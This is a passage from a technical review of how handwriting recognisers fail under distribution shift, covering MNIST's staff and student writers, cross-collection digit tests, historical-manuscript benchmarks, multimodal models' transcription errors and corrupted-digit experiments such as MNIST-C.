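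Training on the students' digits produced about the same error rate on both groups, and the small difference could easily be due to chance. Grother concludes that the students' collection contains most of the staff's ways of writing digits, plus others that the staff rarely used. A student's crossed seven has few close matches among the staff's digits, while a staff member's plain seven has many among the students'. Pixel values also varied 11% more in the students' images. The distance in Ben-David and colleagues' theorem is the same whichever group is used for training, so it could not have predicted this asymmetry.

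On the staff's digits, the classifier trained on students still made twice as many errors as the one trained on staff. This may be because 450 writers with varied styles supply fewer examples of each style than 450 writers who write alike.

Grother's classifier keeps every training image, so even a few crossed sevens can serve as matches, whereas a network trained by gradient descent can neglect a rare style. The classifier's errors therefore suggest that the staff's digits included too few examples of some shapes, or none. The 48 numbers may also have left out useful detail. Describing 75% of the variation took 43 numbers for the staff's digits and 70 for the students', and Grother thought more numbers might bring the two within-group error rates closer together.

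The comparison is also flawed because NIST used an older program to cut the staff's forms into single characters, and this program often failed when characters touched. Each group's 500 forms held about 65,000 digits, but NIST ended up with 53,449 from the staff and 58,646 from the students. If the older program mostly lost messy digits, the staff's collection would look neater than their handwriting was. Grother therefore calls a difference between the writers "only a possible conclusion".

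The results for letters made Grother more cautious still, because neither group's letters were clearly more general than the other's. For capitals, the classifier trained on staff had an error rate of 14.2% on staff and 19.4% on students, while the one trained on students had 16.5% on students and 19.3% on staff. The results for lower-case letters were similar. These results weaken the idea that students simply write in more varied ways, but strengthen the case that changing the source of the handwriting makes classifiers less accurate. For digits, capitals and lower-case letters, the classifier trained on each group did better on that group's writing than the classifier trained on the other group.

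### How MNIST mixed the two groups

The creators of MNIST treated the difference between staff and student handwriting as a nuisance. *The MNIST Database of handwritten digits*, by LeCun and Cortes, states that conclusions should not depend on which samples are used for training and which for testing. The creators therefore split the 500 students evenly between training and testing. They added staff digits to each half to make two sets of 60,000, each with about equal numbers of digits from staff and students. They released only 10,000 of the test digits, half from each group.

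MNIST tests classifiers on the handwriting of people who are not in the training set, but who come from the same two groups as the training writers. Each group supplied 30,000 training digits. The test therefore no longer includes the shift between groups that troubled the contestants in 1992, and LeNet-5's error rate of under 1% does not predict its performance on a third group. Mixing the groups was reasonable for comparing learning methods with one another.

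Yadav and Bottou traced the digits to their writers and found that the staff half of the MNIST test set comes from only 48 people. Because the staff's digits are so clean, they add little to the total error, and differences between MNIST scores mostly reflect performance on the students' digits. With the recovered writer records, researchers can also separate the two groups' digits and repeat Grother's comparison with a modern network. They would need to check the order of the test images, because LeCun and Cortes say the staff's digits come first, but Yadav and Bottou found the students' digits there.

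### Three collections converted to one format

Seewald (2012), in *On the Brittleness of Handwritten Digit Recognition Models*, tested classifiers on three collections with separate origins, MNIST, USPS and DIGITS. USPS contains digits from American envelopes. DIGITS came from fewer than 40 students on a course Seewald taught in 2005, who each wrote 100 digits in a regular grid. The training sets contained 60,000 images in MNIST, 7,291 in USPS and 1,893 in DIGITS.

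Seewald converted USPS and DIGITS to MNIST's format by placing each digit's centre of mass in the middle of a 28 × 28 image, keeping the digit's proportions, and adjusting the brightness of DIGITS to match MNIST. The CNN was a reconstruction of the kind LeCun and colleagues used, and its training included artificially distorted digits. Its error rates on the three test sets were as follows.

| CNN trained on | MNIST | USPS | DIGITS |
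|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.74% | 3.48% | 8.24% |
| USPS | 4.25% | 3.08% | 27.56% |
| DIGITS | 21.43% | 30.0% | 5.73% |

Seewald compares each classifier's error on the other collections with its error on its own test set. For the CNN trained on MNIST, the error was almost five times as high on USPS and eleven times as high on DIGITS. Seewald calls this brittleness and concludes that none of the classifiers could transfer what it had learned to the other collections.

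That conclusion is too strong for the step from MNIST to USPS. A CNN trained on USPS itself misread 3.08% of the USPS test digits, or 62 of 2,007, while the CNN trained on MNIST misread 70. Most of the rise in error from 0.74% on MNIST to 3.48% on USPS therefore reflects harder test digits, although the larger MNIST training set may also have offset some of the effect of unfamiliar handwriting. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, notes that people cannot recognise a sizeable share of the USPS digits but can read essentially all of MNIST. The official USPS test set is also harder than the rest of the collection. The CNN trained on MNIST had an error rate of 1.72% on all of USPS, which implies about 1.2% on the training portion.

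The results for DIGITS are much stronger evidence of a failure to transfer. The CNN trained on USPS had nearly four times as many training images as the one trained on DIGITS, but it made almost five times as many errors on the DIGITS test. Training-set size also can't explain the poor results when classifiers were trained on DIGITS and tested on other datasets. Seewald's best type of classifier misread about 2% of the MNIST test digits when trained on about 1,800 MNIST images, but 17.8% when trained on 1,893 DIGITS images.

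Some of the errors on DIGITS could involve concept shift, such as European 1s that look like American 7s. Seewald reports only total error rates, so readers cannot check whether 1s and 7s were a particular problem.

### The effect of features and classifier type

Seewald also trained other classifiers, some on raw pixels and some on gradient features. To compute gradient features, a program divides the image into a 5 × 5 grid and measures how strongly the brightness changes in each of eight directions within each cell. The resulting 200 numbers describe the directions of the strokes and are less sensitive than raw pixels to the strokes' exact position. Another variant used tangent distance, which measures how much the pixels of two images differ while allowing for small distortions. The following error rates are for classifiers trained on MNIST.

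| Classifier | MNIST | USPS | DIGITS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour, pixels | 3.09% | 17.49% | 19.21% |
| Nearest neighbour, tangent distance | 1.51% | 5.63% | 13.53% |
| Support vector machine, pixels | 1.27% | 11.56% | 16.20% |
| Support vector machine, gradients | 0.47% | 4.43% | 8.07% |
| CNN, pixels | 0.74% | 3.48% | 8.24% |

Every classifier did worse on the other collections than on MNIST, and classifiers with similar results on MNIST sometimes differed widely on the others. The support vector machine that used pixels was only about half a point behind the CNN on MNIST, but eight points behind on USPS. It also beat the nearest-neighbour classifier with tangent distance on MNIST, but made twice as many errors as that classifier on USPS. The CNN had the advantage of training on distorted digits, so its lead cannot be attributed to its filters alone.

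Tangent distance removed about two thirds of the nearest-neighbour classifier's errors on USPS, but less than a third on DIGITS. This suggests that, at least for a classifier that compares pixels, much of the difference between MNIST and USPS consists of small changes in position, size, slant or stroke thickness. DIGITS seems to differ from MNIST in other ways too.

Seewald then trained on two collections combined and tested on the third, after cutting the larger training set to the size of the smaller to balance the sources. The CNN's error rates were 7.03% on MNIST, 6.57% on USPS and 11.85% on DIGITS when each was left out of training. The best alternative, a support vector machine with gradient features, had error rates of 5.94%, 6.58% and 10.75%. Adding a second source therefore did not bring error rates on a third collection down to the level usual when training and test digits come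 from the same collection.

These results are weak evidence on whether variety helps, because the amount of training data changed as well. For example, the CNN's error on DIGITS was 8.24% when it was trained on all 60,000 MNIST images and 11.85% when it was trained on about 7,300 images each from MNIST and USPS. Training on the USPS images alone gave a higher error, 27.56%. A fair test would compare training on one source with training on two, using the same total number of images.

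### Writing style and preprocessing

The three collections differ in their writers, pens, paper, scanners and preprocessing (the steps that turn a scan into a small, clean image). The USPS digits, for instance, had already been reduced to 16 × 16 pixels, and enlarging them cannot restore the lost detail. Seewald's design cannot separate the effects of different handwriting from the effects of these other differences.

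The brightness correction shows that the technical differences mattered. It left the handwriting unchanged, but Seewald found that it removed almost a third of the errors that the CNN trained on MNIST made on DIGITS. The final error rate on the whole of DIGITS was 8.74%, so without the correction it would have been around 12 or 13%. Seewald thought the corrected digits looked less like MNIST than the originals did.

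The digits in DIGITS were also about 12.5% narrower or flatter than those in MNIST, judging by the ratio of width to height. When Seewald adjusted for this as well, the error rose almost to its level before the brightness correction. Making two collections more alike in one measurable respect does not reliably make a classifier more accurate. The remaining 8.74% error cannot be attributed to handwriting either, since other technical differences may have survived the conversion.

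Because of a rounding error, MNIST digits sit on average half a pixel away from the centre of the image, an offset that people would hardly notice but that classifiers learn. Yadav and Bottou report that training on correctly centred digits gives substantially worse results on the standard test, even though the writers are the same and only the preprocessing differs. To measure such effects one at a time, researchers have to alter the images deliberately, as in later experiments with artificially corrupted MNIST digits.

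### Fresh digits from the same population

Researchers had compared methods on the same 10,000 MNIST test digits for 25 years. Classifiers may therefore also score low on a new collection because researchers chose methods that happened to suit those digits. If so, error rates should rise on any new digits, even without distribution shift.

Yadav and Bottou could test this because 50,000 of the 60,000 digits in the original test set were never released. They reconstructed the missing digits from NIST's files by working out how MNIST's creators had processed the images. Their reconstruction, QMNIST, is close enough to MNIST that training LeNet-5 on it instead made no significant difference. The classifiers below were all trained on the original MNIST training set.

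| Classifier | Standard test digits | Recovered digits |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 2.95% | 3.19% |
| Support vector machine | 1.47% | 1.80% |
| LeNet-5 | 0.82% | 1.08% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41% | 0.51% |
| VGG-11 | 0.37% | 0.53% |
| Three networks combined | 0.24% | 0.32% |

The error rates rose slightly but the ranking hardly changed. ResNet-18 and VGG-11, two modern CNNs, swapped places, but the differences between them are too small to mean much. Yadav and Bottou attribute the stable ranking to the fact that researchers compare classifiers on the same digits. Suppose classifier A misreads 200 of 10,000 digits and classifier B misreads 170. Their margins of error, about 0.3 points each way, overlap. But if 160 of the errors are shared, A alone misreads 40 digits and B alone misreads 10. With 95% confidence, A is worse if

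errors by A alone − errors by B alone ≥ 1.7 × √(errors by A alone + errors by B alone)

The left side is 30 and the right side is about 12, so A is clearly worse. The shared errors, which mostly reflect how hard the test digits are, do not affect the comparison.

Yadav and Bottou interpret the small rise in error as an effect of repeated use of the test set. Some of it may instead come from the writers, since the staff half of the standard test represents only 48 people. The rise is much smaller than in Seewald's experiment, where a similar CNN's error went from 0.74% on MNIST to 8.24% on DIGITS. In Seewald's results, the ranking of methods also changed between collections, whereas it barely changed on fresh digits from the same population. Yadav and Bottou conclude that a shift in the data is far more dangerous than overuse of a good test set. Their experiment measured only the effect of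 overuse, but the earlier comparisons of different collections support the conclusion.

### A collection with recorded writer characteristics

Using the same pen, paper and scanner for everyone makes a handwriting study more controlled. Beaulac and Rosenthal (2022) did this in *Introducing a new high-resolution handwritten digits data set with writer characteristics*. They had 97 people write each digit 14 times in a grid with a new marker pen. The researchers also recorded each writer's age, gender, height, handedness, education, language of schooling and usual way of writing, such as by hand or on a keyboard.

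Twenty-five CNNs voting together could identify the writer of a single digit 62% of the time, compared with about 1% for guessing. Their training set included other digits by the same people, as the task required. The networks could therefore often recognise personal style from one small image. If a developer splits a digit collection at random by image instead of by writer, this can unfairly raise a classifier's score on its internal test, just as several pictures of one mole can.

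The writers' recorded characteristics were much harder to predict. For these tests, Beaulac and Rosenthal used different writers in the training and test sets, so that the networks could not identify a writer from the training set and reproduce that person's details.

| Characteristic | Always giving the commonest answer | 25 CNNs voting |
|---|---|---|
| Handedness | 86.6% | 83.0% |
| Language of schooling | 77.3% | 76.2% |
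| Education | 56.7% | 47.3% |
| Gender | 52.6% | 54.8% |
| Usual way of writing | 46.4% | 47.8% |

None of the networks clearly did better than always giving the most common answer. Beaulac and Rosenthal still suspect that handwriting is weakly linked to handedness, education and language, because the voting group did better on these than a single network. With about 29 writers in each test set, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. It also can't rule out differences between countries, since more than three quarters of the writers had gone to school in French. But it suggests that developers can't ensure a good range of handwriting styles just by recruiting a balanced mix of men and women or of left- and right-handers.

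LeNet-5's accuracy on digits also rose slightly, from 94.0% to 95.5%, when Beaulac and Rosenthal gave it the writer's identity along with the image. This would make sense if some shapes are ambiguous until the reader knows the writer's habits. The gain applies only to writers already in the training set, and Beaulac and Rosenthal do not make clear whether their other digit tests used new writers. They also did not test an MNIST-trained classifier on their digits, although they supply a version of the collection at MNIST's image size for use with existing programs.

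### Digits from Swedish church records

Failures are much larger on old handwriting. Beaulac and Rosenthal describe the ARDIS collection as coming from church documents that priests wrote between 1895 and 1970. The priests used dip pens and several handwriting styles, including Gothic and copperplate. One version contains 7,600 single digits in MNIST's format. The collection's creators cleaned these digits by hand.

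ARDIS's creators trained a CNN on MNIST that was right on 99.2% of MNIST's own test digits but only 58.8% of 1,000 ARDIS digits. It often read a 2 as a 5 or an 8, and a 7 as a 2. A CNN of the same design trained on 6,600 other ARDIS digits was right on 98.6% of the same 1,000, so the old digits were legible. Nearly all of the 40-point gap therefore comes from the mismatch between training and test images, unlike the gap between MNIST and USPS. The 98.6% may be somewhat too high, because the creators split the digits at random and the same priest's writing could appear in both the training and test sets.

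Accuracy was about equally poor in both directions. With 6,600 training digits from each collection, a CNN with three filter layers was right on 59.5% of ARDIS after training on MNIST, and on 57.3% of MNIST after training on ARDIS. This two-way failure resembles Grother's result for letters more than the one for digits. As with Seewald's collections, some of the gap may come from how the images were made, since ARDIS began as colour photographs of aged paper.

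*CArDIS* reports that several types of classifier trained on existing character collections also struggled with its 116,000 images of letters from historical Swedish documents. Another collection, *DIDA*, has 250,000 historical digits in their original size and colour. Researchers could use it to measure how much the cleaning and resizing contribute to such failures.

Including a small number of old digits from ARDIS in the training data made a CNN much better at reading that collection. The creators of ARDIS trained the CNN on 9,000 MNIST digits and 990 ARDIS digits, then tested it on 10,000 MNIST digits and 1,000 ARDIS digits together. It got 97.6% right, making about 262 errors. Even if all the errors were on ARDIS digits, it read at least 73.8% of the ARDIS digits correctly, compared with 58.8% after training on all 60,000 MNIST digits alone. By the same calculation, training on the full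 training sets of both collections raised ARDIS accuracy to at least 92.7%.

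## Tests on whole numbers and lines of handwriting

A digit classifier receives one character at a time, already separated from its neighbours. A program that reads a cheque or a letter must also work out where each character begins and ends, a task called segmentation. In joined-up writing, "cl" can look just like "d", so the same strokes may spell "clear" or "dear". A reader can usually work out the right word from the rest of the sentence. Numbers can follow rules too. For example, only 37,988 of the 100,000 possible five-digit ZIP codes are in use.

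Context helps a program read unclear characters, but a program that has learned which letters usually follow one another in English may misread clear handwriting in another language.

### Errors in ZIP codes, cheques and times

A five-digit ZIP code is correct only if every digit is. If a classifier misreads 1% of digits and its errors are independent, the share of ZIP codes it gets wrong is

1 − 0.99^5 ≈ 4.9%

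Errors on one person's digits are not independent, because someone whose 4s look like 9s probably writes them that way most of the time. Suppose a classifier misreads 0.5% of the digits written by 90% of writers, and 5.5% of those written by the other 10%. The average is still 1%, and the ZIP code error rate falls only slightly, to 4.7%, because more of the errors occur in the same codes. But the classifier misreads about 25% of the ZIP codes written by the smaller group, compared with 2.5% for everyone else.

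In *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges*, Kiri Wagstaff built each number from a single person's digits, using the writer records that Yadav and Bottou had recovered. To make a ZIP code, a program chose a valid code and a writer at random, then picked one of that writer's images for each digit. Wagstaff made 10,000 each of ZIP codes, cheque amounts and times of day. The cheque amounts follow Benford's law, so about 30% begin with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9, as in many real-world figures.

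Wagstaff trained several classifiers on MNIST and had them read each digit separately. The "expected" column below shows the ZIP code error rate calculated from the single-digit error rate, assuming errors are independent.

| Classifier | MNIST digits | ZIP codes, expected | ZIP codes, actual | Cheque amounts | Times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 2.07% | 9.9% | 7.0% | 7.9% | 5.2% |
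| CNN, 3 layers | 1.40% | 6.8% | 4.4% | 5.0% | 3.1% |
| CNN, 5 layers | 1.27% | 6.2% | 4.2% | 4.6% | 3.1% |
| CNN, 7 layers | 0.83% | 4.1% | 3.0% | 3.3% | 2.3% |

All the classifiers did worse on whole numbers than on single digits, but better on ZIP codes than expected. Wagstaff suggests this is because some digits are harder than others and ZIP codes contain a different mix of them. ZIP codes contain few 8s and 9s, for instance. Errors also cluster by writer, which would lower the error rate on ZIP codes a little.

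Another likely reason is that the writers are different. MNIST had already used all 500 students, so the 2,505 writers Wagstaff added were census staff, whose digits are easier to read. Students wrote half of the MNIST test digits but make up only about one in seven of the benchmark's test writers.

Checking whether a number is valid catches more errors in some tasks than in others. Of the 299 ZIP codes that the 7-layer CNN misread, it read 148 as codes that do not exist, which a check against the official list would catch. A similar check would catch 80 of its 229 misread times but only 6 of its 332 misread cheque amounts, since almost any amount is possible. The number of errors also does not reliably indicate their cost. The 5-layer CNN misread more cheques than the 7-layer CNN, but its errors added up to less money.

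None of these classifiers used a writer's other digits as a guide. Suppose a classifier trained on people who leave 80% of their 7s uncrossed rates a plain stroke as equally likely to be a 1 or a 7. If the writer's other numbers show that this person leaves only 5% of 7s uncrossed, the odds of a 7 fall by a factor of 16, and the probability of a 1 rises from 50% to 94%. Wagstaff leaves such methods to future work, so nobody has yet measured the gain on this benchmark. The closest evidence comes from Beaulac and Rosenthal, who found a rise of 1.5 percentage points when they gave LeNet-5 the identity of each digit's writer.

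The benchmark shows how errors accumulate, but it is a weak test of new handwriting because its writers come from the same two groups as MNIST's. It also doesn't test segmentation, since Wagstaff joined single digits that NIST had already cut out of the forms.

### Lines from unfamiliar collections

The usual measure for lines of text is the character error rate (CER):

CER = (wrong characters + missing characters + extra characters) / characters in the correct text

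The character error rate (CER) is the smallest number of single-character corrections needed to turn a program's output into the correct text, divided by the number of characters in the correct text. If a program reads "clear" as "dear", fixing the error takes two corrections, so the CER for that word is 2/5, or 40%. The rate can exceed 100% if a program adds a lot of text that is not on the page.

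*On the Generalization of Handwritten Text Recognition Models* (Garrido-Munoz and Calvo-Zaragoza, 2025) tested eight network designs on seven collections in English, French, Spanish, German and Latin. Each design was trained from scratch on one collection, then tested on held-out lines from that collection and on the other six collections. This gave 8 × 7 × 6 = 336 tests on unfamiliar collections. The table shows the CER of VAN, the design that did best in those tests. For each collection, the last column gives VAN's lowest CER after training on one of the other six.

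| Test collection | Trained on the same collection | Trained on the best other collection |
|---|---|---|
| IAM, modern English | 6.6% | 28.6% |
| Rimes, modern French | 5.6% | 21.3% |
| Bentham, English, 18th–19th century | 7.4% | 26.6% |
| George Washington, English, 1755 | 9.3% | 32.0% |
| Rodrigo, Spanish, 1545 | 2.3% | 38.5% |
| Saint Gall, Latin, 9th–12th century | 7.8% | 39.8% |
| READ 2016, German, 15th–19th century | 7.5% | 75.3% |

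Across the eight designs, the average character error rate ranged from 5.3% to 9.7% on the training collection and from 37.4% to 53.9% on the others. Even the high rates on the other collections are optimistic, because someone with no labelled lines from a new collection could not know which training source would work best.

The low error rates in the middle column show that a network can read these lines when it is trained on similar ones. As with the Swedish church records, most of the gap therefore comes from the mismatch between training and test data. However, four of the collections were each written by one person, so the networks trained on them were tested on the same person's handwriting.

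The networks ranged from 1.7 million to 90 million weights, but the larger ones did not do better on unfamiliar collections. Garrido-Munoz and Calvo-Zaragoza also tried using labelled lines from the new collection to choose when to stop training, but this made almost no difference.

### Differences in language and appearance

To find out what drives the error, the researchers measured how much each pair of collections differed in appearance and in text. For appearance, they trained a network to compress and rebuild images from one collection, then measured how badly it rebuilt images from the other. For text, they compared how often each sequence of one to five characters occurs:

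text difference = sum of P(s) × log(P(s)/Q(s)) over all sequences s

P(s) is the frequency of sequence s in the training collection, and Q(s) is its frequency in the new one. The researchers calculated the difference separately for each sequence length and averaged the results. A sequence such as "sch", which is common in German and rare in Spanish, adds to the difference between the two languages.

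Garrido-Munoz and Calvo-Zaragoza then used factor analysis, which groups measurements that rise and fall together. The group that mainly reflected text differences had a correlation of 0.62 with error on new collections, and the group that reflected visual differences had a correlation of −0.3. They conclude that text matters most and appearance has a modest effect. *Zero-Shot Synthetic-to-Real Handwritten Text Recognition via Task Analogies* (2026) builds on that conclusion.

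The correlation for appearance is negative, which means that errors tended to decrease as images became less alike, the opposite of their interpretation. Their measure of appearance may respond mostly to ink and paper and miss differences in letter shapes. Language and letter shapes also tend to change together, so either or both could make the German records difficult.

A further experiment better isolates the effect of language. The researchers generated lines of text in all five languages with the same 4,000 handwriting-style fonts, and used them for training instead of real handwriting. Average CER on the real collections fell by about 6 points when the generated text was in whichever other language worked best, and by just over 11 points when it was in the same language as the test collection. With the fonts held constant, matching the language therefore reduced CER by about 5 more points.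 This benefit is small compared with the average gap of 37.6 points between familiar and unfamiliar collections, but it may be an underestimate, since modern text does not match the spelling and vocabulary of a manuscript from 1545.

Designs that rely more on language did somewhat worse. Four of the eight predict each character partly from the characters before it, so they learn the spelling patterns of the training text. Their CER on unfamiliar collections averaged 48.7%, compared with 40.4% for the other four, which use connectionist temporal classification, a method that scores the possible characters at each position along the line and then merges repeats. The designs also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

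A program that fails on unfamiliar handwriting does less damage if it can detect that the handwriting is unfamiliar. Prijatelj, Grieggs and colleagues (2021), in *Handwriting Recognition with Novelty*, combined a line reader with a detector for new writers, new characters and changes in the page's appearance, such as blurring. They distinguished changes that barely affect reading from those that cause errors, such as a stain that a program keeps reading as a letter. After more than 55,000 tests, they concluded that the method was feasible but needed more work to come close to human reading.

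### General multimodal models on historical pages

Mattingly (2026), in *Where the Readings Disagree*, describes a shift in handwriting recognition from specialised systems to multimodal models. The specialised systems cut a page into lines and read each one. A multimodal model takes an image of the page with a written instruction, such as "transcribe this", and answers in text. Companies rarely publish these models' training data, so researchers often cannot be sure that a test page was not part of it.

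The best results are close to those of a human typist. Generative History's *Gemini 3 Solves Handwriting Recognition and it's a Bitter Lesson* reports a test on 50 English documents from the 18th and 19th centuries, chosen because they were unlikely to be in the training data. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a character error rate of 1.67%, compared with 4.28% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 16.81% for OpenAI's model. Gemini's rate was 0.69% after excluding differences in punctuation and capitalization, as well as ambiguous or illegible passages.

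Those results do not carry over to every language and period. *METATR* (Boillet, Tarride and Kermorvant, 2026) tested models on 453 images in 29 languages, usually with about ten images per collection. The CERs for six of the handwritten collections were as follows.

| Collection | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAM, modern English | 4.0% | 4.4% | 5.5% |
| RIMES, modern French letters | 3.9% | 2.7% | 3.5% |
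| NorHand, Norwegian letters and diaries, 19th–20th century | 8.3% | 10.2% | 24.9% |
| HORAE, medieval Latin prayer books | 7.4% | 11.7% | 52.6% |
| ScribbleLens, Dutch ships' journals, 16th–18th century | 49.7% | 27.8% | 77.4% |
| READ 2016, German records, 15th–19th century | 56.3% | 48.8% | 72.8% |

Over all the handwritten images, Gemini's CER was 28.5% and Claude's 31.2%. IAM and RIMES have been standard test collections for years, so the models may have trained on them. Line readers trained on other collections did badly on READ 2016, while those trained on it had CERs of only 5% to 17%. The line readers' figures are not strictly comparable with those of the multimodal models, which had to read whole pages, where reading columns or lines in the wrong order also counts as error.

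Gemini 3 Pro gave uneven results on medieval English legal cases in Latin. *Democratizing the medieval English legal tradition* (2026) found that it transcribed three cases acceptably, with fewer than 30% of words wrong, but returned the wrong number of lines for nine others. Gemini 2.5 Pro had produced no reasonable transcription of any case, so progress has been fast.

In *ATHAAR* (2026), a test on medieval Arabic scientific manuscripts, the smaller Gemini 3 Flash had a character error rate (CER) of 16.3% to 21.7%. The CER was only 2 to 4 points higher on different treatises than on copies of the same chapter. Two models specialised in reading text had CERs above 75% when given no example transcriptions.

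### Misread strokes and plausible substitutes

Multimodal models make both visual and language errors. On historical pages, *CHURRO* (2025) reports confusions between similar letters, such as "o" and "ø", and invented text that fits the context. On historical Uruguayan documents, *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026) found that multimodal models silently corrected some spelling mistakes and left others. DocTR, a conventional program, kept the original spelling but misread some letters. Surya, a multimodal model, often turned unclear Spanish words into English ones. *Error Patterns in Historical OCR* (2026) also found that a multimodal model substituted plausible words more often than a dedicated text recogniser.

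A model that corrects a writer's mistakes causes serious problems when those mistakes matter, as in a student's exam. In *OmniHandwritingOCR*, Guo, Zhang and Jiang (2026) kept the writers' errors in the reference transcriptions and found that several models corrected them.

In *WildHandBench*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how common such substitutions are in 500 handwritten documents, mostly in Chinese or English. They used a separate language model to compare the probability of each mistaken passage with that of the correct one. If the mistake was more probable, or had no counterpart on the page, they attributed it to the reader's expectations. By this measure, expectations caused 63% to 79% of the errors of models that could read the documents reasonably well, compared with 49% of people's errors.

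Most of that difference disappears for ordinary text, where the share of errors attributed to expectations was 71% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 67% for people. The overall figures give equal weight to text, tables and formulas, and the measure attributes nearly all of the models' formula errors to expectations, probably because standard formula notation is so predictable. The measure cannot prove what caused an error, because a misread stroke can produce a more common word by chance.

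Individual examples show more clearly how people and models differ in handling illegible writing. In one medical note, the human reader put question marks where the diagnosis was unclear, while Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced acute inflammation of the abdominal lymph nodes and intestine with diverticulitis and polyps. It also turned an instruction to continue oral medication into the names of two drugs, one with a dose.

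On the more legible English documents, the substitutions were mostly minor. Generative History found that 61% of Gemini 3 Pro's errors made the text more probable than the original, typically by standardising capitals, punctuation or spelling. Another 6% were errors in names and numbers. Context seldom helps with these, since a letter dated 1765 could just as well be from 1766.

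## Experiments that alter the image and leave the diagnosis or digit unchanged

A high error rate on images from a new source can have several causes at once. Researchers can isolate one of them by altering a single feature of an image and running the same classifier on both versions. For example, they can add a scale bar beside a mole, which doesn't affect the diagnosis. If the classifier's answer changes, the bar must be responsible, because nothing else has changed.

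These experiments deliberately create covariate shift by altering the image while keeping its label the same. They work only if the digit stays legible or the signs of disease stay visible, and if nothing changes except the feature being tested. Several of the experiments below don't fully meet one of these conditions.

### Corrupted digits

*MNIST-C* (Mu and Gilmer, 2019) alters the MNIST test digits in 15 ways. Some alterations imitate a poor camera (noise, motion blur) or poor viewing conditions (fog, frosted glass, a change in brightness). Others move, resize, slant or rotate the digit, or add splotches, dotted lines or zigzags. One inverts a vertical stripe down the middle of the image, and another replaces the strokes with their outlines.

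Mu and Gilmer chose these alterations from 31 candidates, looking for ones that caused errors, left the digit readable, could plausibly occur in the real world and differed in the errors they caused. They set the strength of each so that CNNs did worse but people could still read the digits. They judged readability themselves by looking at the images, and did not formally test it on other readers.

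A simple CNN trained on ordinary MNIST misread 0.78% of the unaltered digits and an average of 9.3% across the benchmark's 15 alterations, about twelve times as many. Mu and Gilmer report an average of 8.79% because they include the unaltered digits. The table gives the CNN's error rates for some of the alterations, before and after fine-tuning on altered digits.

| Alteration | Ordinary training | Fine-tuned on the other alterations | Fine-tuned on this alteration |
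|---|---|---|---|
| Digit moved | 43.7% | 12.6% | 0.9% |
| Outlines only | 32.8% | 26.0% | 0.9% |
| Inverted stripe | 8.5% | 24.6% | 0.7% |
| Fog | 8.3% | 3.4% | 0.7% |
| Zigzag line | 8.2% | 3.9% | 1.0% |
| Digit resized | 4.0% | 14.6% | 0.6% |
| Shot noise (random specks) | 1.7% | 1.9% | 0.9% |

The first two alterations account for more than half of all the errors. Without them, the average error rate falls to 4.9%, which is still six times the error rate on unaltered digits.

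MNIST's creators centred every digit, so the network was never trained on digits elsewhere in the image. This may explain its errors on moved digits, because a CNN's later layers combine strokes partly by position, even though its filters detect the same strokes anywhere. The last column supports this explanation. After fine-tuning on moved digits, the same network misread only 0.9% of them, so the digits were still legible and the architecture could handle movement.

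Training on other alterations helped much less. Mu and Gilmer fine-tuned the CNN on all but one of the 31 candidate alterations, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each. Average accuracy on the omitted alteration rose only from 90.4% to 91.7%. The error rate roughly tripled on the inverted stripe and the resized digits.

Networks trained to resist adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes chosen to fool a classifier, did worse than the ordinary CNN. The three that Mu and Gilmer tested made 2.1 to 2.4 times as many errors on the benchmark, and one misread about 90% of the brightened digits, no better than guessing. Mu and Gilmer point to earlier work on a similar network, which had become robust by treating each pixel as black or white, depending on whether it was brighter than a cut-off near the middle of the range. Nearly all MNIST pixels are close to black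 or white, so small changes have no effect, but a general change in brightness can push large areas across the cut-off. The way a network resists one kind of alteration can therefore make it more vulnerable to another. However, *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reports that training with random noise clearly improves results on MNIST-C.

### Fine detail in photographs of house numbers

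Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, made a subtler alteration. They removed detail that people hardly need, to test whether CNNs depend on it. They used the Fourier transform, which expresses an image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad ones that change slowly across the image to fine ones that alternate from pixel to pixel.

Jo and Bengio took their digits from SVHN, a set of colour photographs of house numbers, each 32 × 32 pixels. Each image can be broken down into 1,024 wave patterns per colour channel. One filter kept only the broadest 61, which blurred the picture. The other deleted a random tenth of the patterns, the same ones in every image, which left visible flaws and sometimes distorted the colours. The paper shows examples in which the digits remain recognisable, but Jo and Bengio did not measure how well people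 read them. The error rates below are for a CNN with 200 layers.

| Trained on | Original photographs | Blurred | Randomly filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 1.9% | 8.3% | 2.4% |
| Blurred | 3.6% | 4.9% | 4.8% |
| Randomly filtered | 3.0% | 9.9% | 2.0% |
| All three | 1.9% | 4.9% | 2.1% |

Blurring the test photographs raised the error rate of the network trained on the originals by 6.4 percentage points. A network trained on blurred photographs still misclassified 4.9% of them, so about 3.0 of those points reflect the loss of useful detail. The other 3.4 come from the mismatch between training and test images. The same comparison separated the effect of difficult handwriting from that of unfamiliar handwriting in Grother's experiment.

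The mismatch mattered far more for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object. Blurring the test images raised the error of a network trained on the originals from 5.2% to 23.4%. A network trained on blurred images had an error of only 7.1% on blurred images and 6.4% on sharp ones. One explanation is that a sharp photograph still contains all the broad patterns of a blurred one, whereas a network trained on sharp photographs can come to depend on fine detail that blurring destroys. Using 200 layers instead of 92 made little difference on either collection.

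Jo and Bengio conclude that CNNs tend to learn surface regularities of their training images instead of abstract concepts, but their results support a weaker claim. The network trained on sharp house numbers still read about 92% of the blurred ones correctly, so much of what it had learned did not depend on fine detail. They have better reason to doubt that training on all three versions solves the problem, since the network may have learned only to tolerate those two filters. Two years later, Mu and Gilmer found that networks handled familiar alterations but often failed on new ones, which is consistent with that doubt.

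Jo and Bengio left out MNIST because its digits became hard to recognise after filtering, but *Learning Robust Representations by Projecting Superficial Statistics Out* (2019) applied the filters to it. In one version, the training digits 0 to 4 had one pattern, the training digits 5 to 9 had another, and the test digits had a third. A classifier can use the pattern as a shortcut, like the colours in Coloured MNIST.

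### Surgical ink beside moles

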